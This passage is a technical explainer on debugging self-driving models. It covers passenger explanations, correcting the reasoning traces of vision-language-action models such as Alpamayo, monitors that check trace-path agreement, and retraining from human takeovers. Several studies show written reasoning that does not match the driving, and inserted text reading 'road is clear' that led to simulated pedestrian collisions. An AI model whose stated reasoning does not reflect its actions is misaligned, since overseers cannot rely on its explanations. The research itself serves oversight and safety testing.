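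If a person marks the cone as the wrong cue, engineers can add a penalty for using it:

training loss = driving error + λa²

Here λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The loss now reaches its minimum of zero only when a = 0 and b = 1. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses this kind of penalty for neural networks, applying it to how strongly the output responds to the marked inputs. Teso and Kersting instead generate training examples in which the marked cue changes but the correct answer does not. In the driving example, engineers would add examples of trucks without cones, labelled "brake", and the equal weights would no longer fit the data.

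Most of the evidence comes from outside driving. Schramowski and colleagues (2020), for instance, used such corrections on a network that detected disease in sugar beet leaves partly from the material around them. The method also depends on the person marking the right cue. In the Motional test, the operator would have marked the cone, but a penalty on cones would not have removed the phantom vehicle. It might also have made the planner less careful at roadworks, where cones can close a lane. Before engineers penalise a cue, they should check that removing it in a replay changes the driving.

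### What wrong explanations do to passengers

Explanations give passengers more to react to, including mistakes in the explanations themselves. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025), 232 people in the United States watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds in which the car explained itself through speech and text on the dashboard. Each person saw nine scenarios in three versions, with identical driving but different explanations. In one scenario, the car braked for a pedestrian. One version explained this correctly, another called the pedestrian a cyclist, and the worst claimed that the car was merging right because of a cyclist. The researchers later dropped three of the 27 drives because the driving itself was imperfect.

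| Average response | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car, 0 to 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, 0 to 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving, 0 to 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant. The last row matters most for anyone who collects feedback, because confidence in the driving fell by about 1.5 points when the driving stayed the same and only the stated reason was wrong. A company whose driving ratings fall after an update may therefore have a problem in its explanation software. To tell whether the driving or the explanation caused the drop, engineers need to store the explanation each passenger saw along with the rating.

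Kaufman and colleagues also looked at what would have happened if the car had done what it wrongly announced. When the result would have been a crash, satisfaction and confidence were each almost half a point lower than after harmless mistakes. Comfort was also lower, but not statistically significantly. People's general trust in self-driving cars hardly changed over the session, though they felt afterwards that they understood the cars' decisions less well.

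These results are probably a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size in a real taxi. The participants were young, averaging 23.6 years old, and they watched videos without any risk to themselves. Two thirds of the explanations were wrong, and comparing three versions of one scene makes mistakes easier to notice. Most people can tell when an explanation confuses a pedestrian with a cyclist, but a passenger can't check an explanation that refers to an object hidden behind a lorry, so a mistake there may not reduce their confidence. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work on other AI systems in which non-experts often failed to notice wrong explanations and trusted them. Such misplaced trust could be worse for safety than the loss of comfort they measured.

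### Which judgements to take from whom

An objection to any use of passenger complaints in debugging is that passengers see the symptom but rarely the cause. The evidence mostly supports this. Even Motional's experienced operator, who was sitting in the car and watching the road, got the cause wrong in both the cone and cyclist cases.

People also tend to look for a different kind of cause than engineers need. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain how vehicles behaved in 14 scenarios, and 382 others to rate the explanations. The raters preferred explanations that gave the vehicle a purpose, such as letting someone pass, over ones about how events could have gone differently. How purposeful an explanation seemed was the best predictor of how highly people rated it. People referred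 to the mental states of self-driving cars as readily as to those of human drivers. A passenger may therefore report that the car "wanted to let someone cross" when it had detected nobody. The report is useful as a description of how the stop looked to the passenger, but engineers should not treat it as a finding about the software.

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, found that people want to know why a self-driving car behaves as it does. They showed 17 participants videos of ordinary driving, near-crashes and crashes, and let them question a supposed self-driving car, whose answers a researcher secretly typed. The participants asked more than 300 questions, and some challenged the car's decisions. The videos actually came from cars with human drivers. In one of the researchers' example crashes, the driver looked away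 to search the glove compartment and ran over a kerb. Someone watching the road ahead would see the car hit the kerb but couldn't see why.

In a second study with 83 people, a written explanation followed by answers to questions improved understanding more than answers alone. One likely reason is that people can't ask about a cause that hasn't occurred to them. Engineers' diagnostic tools assume technical knowledge, so they don't solve this problem for passengers. A company may therefore need to give the passenger a short, accurate account of the stop and keep the detailed trace for its engineers.

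Passengers are more reliable about the symptom than about its cause. A passenger is a better source than any log on whether a stop felt frightening, whether it came too late, and what they would have preferred. They may also have noticed something the sensors missed, such as a person waving the car on. Engineers should accept the feelings and preferences as reported, but check claims about the road against the recording. They should decide for themselves which component failed and whether the fault affects other cars, but only after a replay or a road test. If the passenger and the log disagree about whether the lane was empty, engineers shouldn't automatically believe either, because a faulty sensor may have produced the log.

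Even with a better complaint form, a passenger would have had no reason to report the cyclist fault, because the car stopped where it should have. The passenger might even have rated the ride favourably. To find faults like this, engineers have to replay some of the drives that nobody complained about and look for moments when the backup system did what the planner should have done.

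## Correcting the car's written reasoning and checking that the driving changes

When a vision-language-action model (VLA) writes a reasoning trace before it acts, people can correct the trace directly. If it describes the wrong traffic light, anyone watching the recording can spot the mistake and rewrite the sentence. But the correction helps only if it also changes the driving. In the concept-based planner that Motional tested, the final stage could act only on the displayed concepts. In a VLA such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, the camera images also influence the path directly, so the car's driving can contradict its written reasoning.

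### How Alpamayo produces a trace and a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced NVIDIA's reasoning model for driving. The model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. An encoder turns the images into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The language model then writes the reasoning trace one token at a time, followed by tokens that stand for a planned path. A separate decoder uses all of this to produce a series of accelerations and curvatures and converts them into 64 positions a tenth of a second apart, which keeps the path within what a car can physically follow. In road tests, the whole sequence took 99 milliseconds.

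To learn to write traces, the model needs recorded drives with a reason attached to each manoeuvre. NVIDIA found three recurring problems in existing datasets. Some sentences only advised caution, some gave irrelevant reasons such as sunny weather, and some cited events after the manoeuvre, because the labellers had seen the whole clip.

In NVIDIA's Chain of Causation scheme, labellers first choose a clip with a clear driving decision and mark when it had to be made. They then use only the video up to that moment to record what influenced the decision, such as a red light or a cyclist in the car's path. Finally, they pick at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a list of 15, such as yielding or changing lanes, and write a sentence combining the decision and its causes. People do some of this labelling and an automatic pipeline does the rest. As with Kim and colleagues' earlier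 driving explanations, the labellers still have to infer the driver's reasons.

Labelling everything by hand takes a long time. For the dataset *CASCADE* (2026), experts annotated 2,066 clips without help from a model, spending half an hour to two hours on each 20 seconds of video. Labelling about 11.5 hours of driving took them between 1,000 and 4,100 hours. A dataset of this size is more useful for checking automatic labels than for replacing them.

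After training the model on the labelled traces, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning and agreement between the trace and the path. It reports that reasoning quality, as rated by another AI model, rose by 45% and agreement rose by 37%.

### Finding wrong reasoning and rewriting it

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose two tests for correcting a trace. Correctability is whether wrong reasoning can be detected and improved while the model is still writing it. Actionability is whether the improved reasoning then changes the driving in the intended way.

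In one of their examples, Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, was approaching a junction to turn left. The light for traffic going straight on was green, but the left-turn arrow was yellow. The model's reasoning trace correctly described the straight-ahead light as green, but wrongly gave it as the reason to accelerate. When the researchers substituted a trace that identified the yellow arrow and called for a stop, the model planned to slow down towards the stop line. They sampled six paths for each trace and took the one closest to the recorded drive. With the corrected trace, the closest path's average distance from that drive fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m.

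To find and improve wrong traces automatically, the researchers built a second model called TRUST. It works as follows:

1. For each training scene, the researchers sample six traces from the driving model. They keep the scenes where the traces contradict each other.
2. An AI judge compares each trace with the camera images. It marks a trace correct only if the description is true and the manoeuvre suits the scene. The researchers drop any trace that the judge marks unclear.
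3. They train TRUST on about 49,000 of these traces to predict, from the images and the words so far, whether the finished trace will be correct.
4. In use, TRUST updates its prediction after every token and flags the trace if the probability falls below a threshold.
5. While a trace is flagged, TRUST scores the ten likeliest next tokens and shifts the odds towards those that should lead to a correct trace.
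6. Alpamayo plans a path from the finished trace in its usual way. Its own weights stay the same throughout.

The fifth step uses this rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × (score − average score))

The score is the logarithm of the odds that the trace will end up correct, and β, which the researchers set to 15 for driving, controls how strongly TRUST intervenes. Suppose that only two words are possible, that the model gives "green" 80% and "yellow" 20%, and that "yellow" scores 0.2 higher. TRUST multiplies the odds of "yellow" by exp(15 × 0.2), or about 20, so odds of four to one for "green" become five to one for "yellow". Because a small difference in score can change which word is more likely, an inaccurate score can turn a correct trace into a wrong one.

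In a test on 730 traces from new scenes, TRUST agreed with the judge 88.9% of the time. It flagged 86.4% of the wrong traces and 10.3% of the correct ones. For 1,000 traces with the same share of errors, that gives:

| Judge's label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 208 | 33 | 241 |
| Correct | 78 | 681 | 759 |
| Total | 286 | 714 | 1,000 |

An engineer who reviewed only the 286 flagged traces would find 208 errors and miss the other 33. More than a quarter of the flags would be false alarms.

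Steering raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. It repaired 76.1% of the wrong traces but spoiled 5.6% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 traces, it would repair about 183 and leave roughly 100 wrong, including about 43 that it spoiled. A more cautious method has Alpamayo write four traces and picks the one TRUST scores highest. This spoiled only 1.4% of the correct traces but repaired just 46.0% of the wrong ones, and it can't help when all four are wrong.

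An AI model, Claude Opus 5, supplied the correctness labels, not people. The 88.9% therefore measures agreement with that model, and TRUST may have learned some of its mistakes. According to the judge's instructions, judges are most often wrong about which lane a vehicle is in. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 100 of the scenes. By its labels, the share of correct traces rose from 67.8% to 79.5%, and TRUST caught 71.2% of the wrong ones. The traces still improved under the second judge, though both correctness figures were lower, and the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

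*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) used human judges, who also found many errors. They labelled 150 reasoning traces from Alpamayo 1.5 and considered 50 unreliable, 43 of them because the trace made a claim about the scene that the images didn't support. They judged 61 of the 75 traces about keeping to a lane reliable, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving. One annotator labelled most of the traces alone, and a second agreed on nine of the ten that both labelled.

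### Fewer collisions on some drives

Karnik and colleagues then ran Alpamayo on 888 clips in a simulator, with and without TRUST. They looked separately at the 300 hardest clips, those where the car without TRUST had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path. With TRUST, the car collided in 32 of these clips (10.67%) instead of 46 (15.33%), a statistically significant reduction of 30.4%.

Over all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, which is not statistically significant. Subtracting the results for the 300 hard clips shows that collisions on the other 588 rose from 98 to 104. Chance could easily explain so small a rise, but the 30.4% drop clearly doesn't apply to driving in general. The 300 clips were hard only in that the car strayed. Without TRUST, it collided slightly less often on them than on the rest.

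Choosing clips because one run went badly can make the next run look better, since some of those bad runs were bad luck. But the method that picks the best of four traces drove the same 300 clips, and its collision rate stayed at 15.33%, so luck alone seems unlikely to explain the drop with TRUST.

Other measurements support the conclusion that the driving changed. Across all the clips, the car's greatest distance from the recorded path fell by an average of 5.9%, which was statistically significant. On the hard clips, the number of statements the model wrote about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the car slowed down more in total after them. It still drove faster than the recorded driver, but the difference fell from 2.57 m/s to 2.27 m/s.

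The method is currently too slow for a real car. With TRUST, each planning step took about 2.3 seconds on a data-centre processor, and a car at 12 m/s travels 27 m in that time. Engineers could still use TRUST offline to search recorded drives for traces worth reading.

### Replacing the text to see whether the path changes

Even if a car writes that it will brake and then brakes, the sentence may not have affected the driving. The model may have produced both the sentence and the path directly from the same image. Researchers can test for this by keeping the images fixed, changing only the text, and checking whether the path changes.

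In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning traces of two versions of Alpamayo and another driving VLA, ORION, in a simulator and measured how the planned path changed. They first reinserted each model's own trace to check the procedure, and the path didn't change. ORION's words and actions matched best overall, but the meaning of its words didn't matter. One of its traces shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by an average of 0.437 m. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 m, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.846 m. Correcting a false statement in ORION's trace might therefore change the driving, but nobody could predict how.

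Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of its reasoning traces. On an empty road, traces about a car ahead made it brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 m less than usual. On another road it kept getting stuck while writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. With a trace that called for acceleration, it completed the route every time.

The same influence can be dangerous. In simulation, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for every obstacle when it used its own traces. When the researchers inserted text stating that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, though it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. Someone who corrects a trace wrongly could therefore cause a crash, much as a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin.

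These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real video, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar simulator images made it rely more on the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues used recordings of real drives instead in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They deleted each trace, replaced it with meaningless filler, or changed the decision in it. They also reworded each trace without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the rewording. For comparison, they blanked out the camera images. The table gives the average change in the planned path for three of the models they tested.

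| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace deleted | 0.667 m | 0.219 m | 0.005 m |
| Filler instead of a trace | 0.440 m | 0.027 m | 0.098 m |
| Decision from another scene | 0.112 m | 0.070 m | 0.475 m |
| Decision rewritten to be wrong | 0.261 m | 0.483 m | 0.639 m |
| Decision negated | 0.037 m | 0.101 m | 0.600 m |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

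AutoVLA depended more on having some reasoning text than on the text's content. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern: deleting its reasoning trace changed the path barely more than rewording it did, but a wrong decision in the trace moved the path by up to a fifth as much as blanking the cameras. On these drives, the images alone seem to have been enough to produce roughly the same path, though a false sentence could still change it.

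Manalu and colleagues also found that when Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. This may exaggerate the problem, because they judged direction by where the path ended, and curves in the road could account for some of the 84 mismatches. Yu and colleagues describe a trace that called for a small move to the left on a road that curved right. The car moved left within its lane, but its path ended 6.58 m to the right of its original heading.

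In Yu and colleagues' study, people who judged the whole scene found that the path matched the trace in 74 of the 100 reliable cases. Seven of the 26 paths that didn't match were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did. The researchers also tested automatic monitors that compare the trace with the path. Adding the car's position within its lane cut the best monitor's false alarms on matching pairs from 15 to 4. The monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

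### Driving and reasoning can improve separately

Training can make a car drive better without improving its explanations. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. A human annotator judged whether the reasoning traces differed in substance and whether they fitted the scene. The planned paths often came closer to the recorded driving even when the trace had stayed the same or become worse. This result is hard to reconcile with the 45% gain in reasoning quality that *Alpamayo-R1* reports, which was based on an AI judge's scores. The human evaluation is not conclusive either. Steering accuracy improved most reliably when the reasoning had also improved, so the two were at least partly related.

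Foutter and colleagues tried to train the written reasoning and the driving together. Their critic, Pinocchio, checks whether the description fits the images, whether it supports the justification, whether the justification supports the decision, and whether the path carries out both the justification and the decision. In tests on German roads, a planner trained only for accurate paths passed all these checks in 43.4% of cases. Adding Pinocchio's scores to the reward raised this to 61.4% but increased the average path error by about 4%. An AI model again graded the results. The researchers acknowledge that even reasoning that passes every check may not have guided the car, because the model could have worked out its path another way and written an explanation to match.

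Correcting a model's written reasoning can leave its success rate almost unchanged. Karnik and colleagues applied TRUST to DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm moving household objects in simulation. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. Over 1,509 attempts, however, the robot's success rate went from 78.86% to 78.26%. TRUST turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the text affected the robot's movements but didn't make them more successful overall.

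The researchers then replaced the robot's traces in 100 attempts. It succeeded 86 times with its own reasoning, 89 times with correct reasoning, 90 times with gibberish and 91 times with no reasoning at all. These differences could be due to chance. In the full set of attempts without steering, when the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved the right way 9.0% of the time, moved the wrong way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise barely moved. An engineer reading the improved traces could easily have concluded that the robot was fixed.

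### Before calling the fault fixed

A person correcting a trace first has to make sure that the correction is true. In the yellow-arrow case, they would check the recording to see which light applied to the car's lane, and whether the car could still stop safely. Then they can change only the text and compare the planned paths:

| Text given to the model | Expected result if the trace controls the stop | What a different result would suggest |
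|---|---|---|
| Its own trace, reinserted | The car drives on, as before | The test itself changes the driving |
| The corrected trace | The car stops at the line | The path doesn't depend on this statement |
| The correction in other words | The car stops at the line | The model depends on particular wording |
| The correction with its words shuffled | The car drives on | The model reacts to the text but not its meaning |

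Each test needs several runs because the model can plan different paths from the same trace. For a lane change or a small move to one side, the person should measure the path against the lane rather than the car's original heading. The person also has to run the plan in a simulator to see whether the car stops and whether it starts again when the arrow turns green.

Passing these tests shows that the sentence can change the driving, but the car still has the fault. On the next trip, the model may write about the wrong light again, with nobody there to correct it. Engineers have to retrain the model or change the software, then run the same scene without inserting text. They should also test similar junctions, including ones where the arrow is green and the car should go. If the new version writes about the yellow arrow but drives on, the fault remains. If it stops but still writes that its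 light is green, the driving at this junction has improved, but engineers can't rely on its written reasoning to explain the next mistake.

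## Retraining the driving policy from takeovers and verifying the repair

Once engineers have traced a fault to the driving policy, they can retrain the policy on takeovers, because the person who takes over also shows what the car should have done. They first need to sort the takeovers by reason so that they don't train the whole fleet on one driver's impatience.

### Why copying human driving fails

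The simplest way to train a driving policy is behavioural cloning, which means recording people driving and training a model to choose the same actions in the same situations. But people mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car half a metre too far right and heading for the kerb. When a small steering error puts the car there, the model has little to copy, so its next action is likely to be worse and take the car even further from anything in the recordings.

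These errors build up quickly. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers. It would spend an average of 4.9 steps off course on a 100-step drive and 18.8, nearly four times as many, on a 200-step drive. A model that could recover within one step would average 0.1 and 0.2 steps off course on the same drives. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports a simulator test in which a model that had copied 20,000 steps of human driving completed none of its drives, while people completed 95%.

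Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this problem in 2011 with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects corrections in the situations that the model's own driving leads to:

1. Engineers train a first policy on recorded human driving.
2. They let the policy drive and record every state it reaches.
3. An expert gives the right action for each of those states.
4. Engineers add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat from the second step.

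According to *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues), the number of expert labels DAgger needs grows in proportion to the length of the drive, while the amount of demonstration plain copying needs grows with the square of that length. But labelling every state is tiring, and experts who do it live have to steer without full control of the car. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) warns that the apparent lag makes their labels worse. People respond late and then overcorrect. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds that their labels depend on what they remember, so the same state can get different labels at different times.

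In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, the expert watches the car drive, takes full control when necessary and then hands it back. Training uses what the expert did while in control. On simulated and real driving tasks, HG-DAgger performed better than both DAgger and behavioural cloning.

In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) compare this arrangement to a driving lesson in which the instructor can take the controls. They also train the car to disturb the traffic behind it as little as possible, because a sudden stop that protects one car can disrupt all the drivers following it.

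### What a takeover labels

HG-DAgger learns how the expert recovered, but the timing of a takeover also contains information. Spencer and colleagues use it in Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which treats uninterrupted driving as good enough and the moments just before a takeover as bad. If a person takes over after step 50 of a 70-step drive, EIL labels it like this:

| Part of the drive | Steps | Label | Effect of training |
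|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted driving | 1–35 | Good enough | Keeps the cost of the car's actions below a threshold |
| Just before the takeover | 36–50 | Bad | Raises the cost of the car's actions above the threshold |
| Human control | 51–70 | Copy | Makes the person's action cheaper than the alternatives |

The bad stretch is 15 steps long because the test car planned 15 steps ahead, or about 3 m. By the time someone intervened, the car had usually been planning to go the wrong way for roughly 15 steps.

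Write Q for the cost the model gives an action and B for the threshold. The training penalties for the first two rows are:

good enough: max(0, Q − B)

bad: max(0, B − Q)

With B set to 0, an action with a cost of −0.3 gets no penalty during uninterrupted driving. Just before a takeover, the same cost gets a penalty of 0.3, and training raises the cost. EIL requires the car to drive only well enough that nobody intervenes, not exactly as the person would have.

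Spencer and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn without hitting anything. Behavioural cloning hadn't learned to do this after 1,680 steps of human driving. HG-DAgger needed 223 human steps and EIL needed 311, but the HG-DAgger car weaved. Its steering scored 0.0217 for jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. HG-DAgger had trained largely on abrupt recoveries, so its driving was abrupt too. A team that counts only collisions could miss jerkiness that passengers would notice.

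They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy can learn from emergency stops alone. This is relevant to robotaxis, whose passengers have no steering wheel and so can't demonstrate how to drive. The small car in the experiment also had demonstrations to learn from, so the results don't show how many stops a robotaxi would need to learn from stops alone.

Even a well-timed takeover can contain the wrong action. In the *Q-OIL* study (2026), eight people supervised simulated robot arms and tended to intervene when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on how the researchers grouped the data. Driving is more familiar to most people, so their driving corrections may be better, but engineers shouldn't assume that every one is right.

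*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a safeguard that gives an intervention extra influence only when the expert's action has a higher estimated value than the car's own. However, the system also learns these estimates, and they may be least accurate in the unfamiliar situations where the car most needs correcting.

### When silence is not approval

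EIL depends on someone who watches closely and intervenes promptly. Schwager and colleagues note that methods of this kind perform well only when the expert intervenes consistently. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) explain that a supervisor may take over late because they are distracted, don't notice a small error until it has grown, or trust the car to recover by itself. If the supervisor grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the road.

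Zhu and colleagues compared training methods in a simple driving simulator with human supervisors. The table gives the share of test drives that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36.2% | 44.9% |
| EIL | 100% | 29.9% | 43.8% |
| Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI) | 34% | 23.6% | 39.9% |

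On the highway, EIL produced the fastest car, but every drive ended early. EIL had treated dangerous driving as acceptable because people intervened too late. At the roundabout, though, it did better than HG-DAgger, so late interventions don't always make EIL perform badly.

In LfDI, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, supervisors rate how late they were on a scale from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a takeover that came too late to prevent a crash. They can do this after all the driving is over. Training then compares stretches of driving in pairs and scores a stretch that ended in a takeover as worse than an uninterrupted one, but only if the supervisor was at least as strict during the uninterrupted stretch, because the lack of a takeover by a less attentive supervisor isn't evidence of better driving.

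When the researchers replaced the answers with the level of delay they had asked supervisors to aim for, the share of highway drives that ended early rose from 34% to 58%. Some of the delay was deliberate because of these instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how often supervisors are late in real cars. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger to control a simulated walking figure, using equal amounts of data with different delays. Its average score was 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones.

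*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from the periods without interventions by modelling when people choose to intervene. Any such model must account for whether the person was in a position to object. A test driver watching the road might be, but a robotaxi passenger looking at a phone is not, so engineers should leave that passenger's stretch of driving unlabelled.

### Extending one correction into the future

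A person who takes over early can keep the car from reaching the most dangerous states. That makes training safer, but it leaves the car without examples of what to do in those states. Cai and colleagues' Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) fills some of this gap by predicting where the car was heading.

Suppose the car is moving at 12 m/s towards a parked van and isn't steering around it. Training works as follows:

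1. The car proposes an action, such as driving straight on. A simple motion model predicts where the car would be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating that action.
2. The supervisor sees the predicted path on a screen. If it leads into the van, they take over and steer left.
3. The system saves each state the car really reaches under human control, with the person's action, as an example to copy.
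4. At each of these steps, it also predicts where the car would have gone over the next four steps if it had kept to its own action. At 12 m/s, that is 4.8 m.
5. For the present state and the four predicted ones, it records that steering left is better than driving straight on. One moment of human control therefore produces five comparisons.
6. Training makes the policy more likely to copy the person and to choose the better action in each comparison.

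For a single comparison and a single example, the training loss is:

loss = −log σ(β[log π(better) − log π(worse)]) − log π(human)

π is the probability the policy gives an action, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The first term falls as the better action becomes more likely relative to the worse one, and the last term falls as the policy becomes more likely to copy the person.

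Cai and colleagues tested PPL in heavy traffic in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. Five students aged 20 to 30, all with driving licences and gaming experience, supervised the cars after practising until they could complete ten drives in a row. The researchers trained each interactive method for 10,000 steps, then tested the cars without supervision on roads not used in training. They repeated this training five times for each interactive method and ran 50 test drives per trained model. The table shows PPL and six of the eight baselines.

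| Method | Steps driven by people | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |
| Behavioural cloning | 20,000 | 0% |

The other two baselines completed 11% and 14%. Training with PPL took about 12 minutes. EIL did badly in heavy traffic here, as it had in Zhu and colleagues' highway tests.

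The researchers repeated the comparison with a program as the expert. The program used the same rule for taking over with every method, so differences in when human supervisors chose to intervene couldn't affect the result. PPL completed 80% of test drives after 6,000 steps, while Proxy Value Propagation completed 56% after 10,000.

Much of the gain comes from the comparisons. With the program as the expert, PPL completed 81% of drives after 10,000 steps, but only 42% without the comparisons. Copying the expert's action in the predicted states did even worse, at 36%, because it didn't teach the policy which action to avoid.

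The number of predicted steps that receive a comparison, called the preference horizon, also affects the result. Success rose as the researchers increased it from two steps to four, then levelled off and eventually fell. With a very short horizon, the comparisons miss many of the dangerous states. With a long one, they become less accurate. A gentle turn to the left might be right when the van is 10 m away, but at 3 m the person would steer harder or brake. Cai and colleagues express this trade-off as a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the human:

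performance gap = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

The O means that the gap grows no faster than the expression in brackets. ε is the error left after training. δ_pref measures how far the recorded corrections differ from what a person would really do in the predicted states, and δ_dist measures how far the states in the comparisons differ from those the car reaches. A longer horizon reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. The best horizon in this simulator was four steps, or 0.4 seconds, but engineers would have to find the right value for their own car.

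PPL has been tested only in simulation, not on real roads, and it assumes that the supervisor always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. Its motion model may be less of a problem, because a version that assumed all other traffic stood still completed 78% of drives, compared with 81% with full simulation. But even the best human-trained cars failed on about a quarter of their test drives, so although PPL makes training faster, it doesn't ensure that the resulting policy is safe.

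### Keeping safety feedback separate

Engineers can also show people pairs of recorded drives and ask which is better. Suppose one car crosses an intersection quickly but narrowly misses a cyclist, while another waits and crosses safely. If someone chooses the slower drive, the answer doesn't show whether they object to the near miss or prefer a gentler pace. If both cars nearly hit the cyclist, either choice marks a dangerous drive as better.

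Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore ask two questions. People say which drive does the task better, and separately label each drive safe or unsafe. Their method, PreSa, trains the policy to follow the task preferences while meeting a safety requirement:

minimise preference loss, subject to average agreement with the safety labels ≥ δ

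The policy agrees with the labels when it makes safe drives more likely and unsafe ones less likely. Training puts more weight on safety when this agreement is below the threshold δ and more on task preferences when it is above.

The researchers collected human labels for two tasks in a driving simulator, an intersection and a U-turn. They collected each kind of feedback in a separate session to make one answer less likely to influence the other. Human evaluators then judged the trained cars without knowing which method produced each drive. One comparison method learned from a single overall preference, while the other, Safe RLHF, learned separate models of task performance and safety before training the policy.

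| Method | Safe at the intersection | Safe on the U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% |
| One overall preference | 80% | 73% |
| Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% |

PreSa also received the best ratings for completing the task. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers evaluated only ten drives per method across three training runs. Even if that means 30 drives per method, the gap between 87% and 80% is only two drives. PreSa also learned from more information than the method with one overall preference, which may explain part of its advantage.

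Larger tests with computer-generated labels support the same conclusion. Across nine MetaDrive tasks, the average safety cost was 0.51 for PreSa and 1.25 for Safe RLHF, where anything up to 1 counts as safe. Safe RLHF had slightly higher task performance, at 0.37 compared with 0.32. A stricter safety requirement lowers performance, and keeping the two kinds of feedback separate lets engineers see this trade-off and decide how much performance to give up.

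Because the training requirement applies to the average across drives, individual drives can still be dangerous. At the intersection, 13% of PreSa's drives were unsafe, so meeting the requirement doesn't replace testing the finished car.

### Checking the repair

Suppose engineers have retrained the car that was heading for the parked van. They can check the repair in four steps:

1. **Replay the original case.** They run the old and new versions in the same simulation. The old version should still head for the van, because otherwise the test can't show that the new one is better.
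2. **Vary it.** They change the van's position, the car's speed, the light and the other traffic. Some variations should require a different response, such as waiting when an oncoming lorry leaves no room to pass.
3. **Rerun old cases.** These are regression tests, which check whether the new version has broken something that used to work.
4. **Drive.** They start on a closed track and then move to public roads with a safety driver.

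Regression tests are especially important for an end-to-end network, because retraining it to pass vans can also change how it behaves at crossings. The total score can rise even if the new version fails some cases that the old one passed. If the old version passed 1,940 of 2,000 cases and the new one passes 1,950, it may have fixed 25 cases and broken 15. Engineers need to examine those 15 before release, starting with any that could injure someone.

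On the road, fewer takeovers may mean that the car has improved or that safety drivers have come to trust it. Engineers can reduce this ambiguity by having drivers test the old and retrained policies on the same routes without knowing which is which.

### What 300 successful tests prove

Suppose the new version passes 300 independent variations without a failure. If it really fails in a share p of such situations, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that engineers can't rule out at 95% confidence:

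(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

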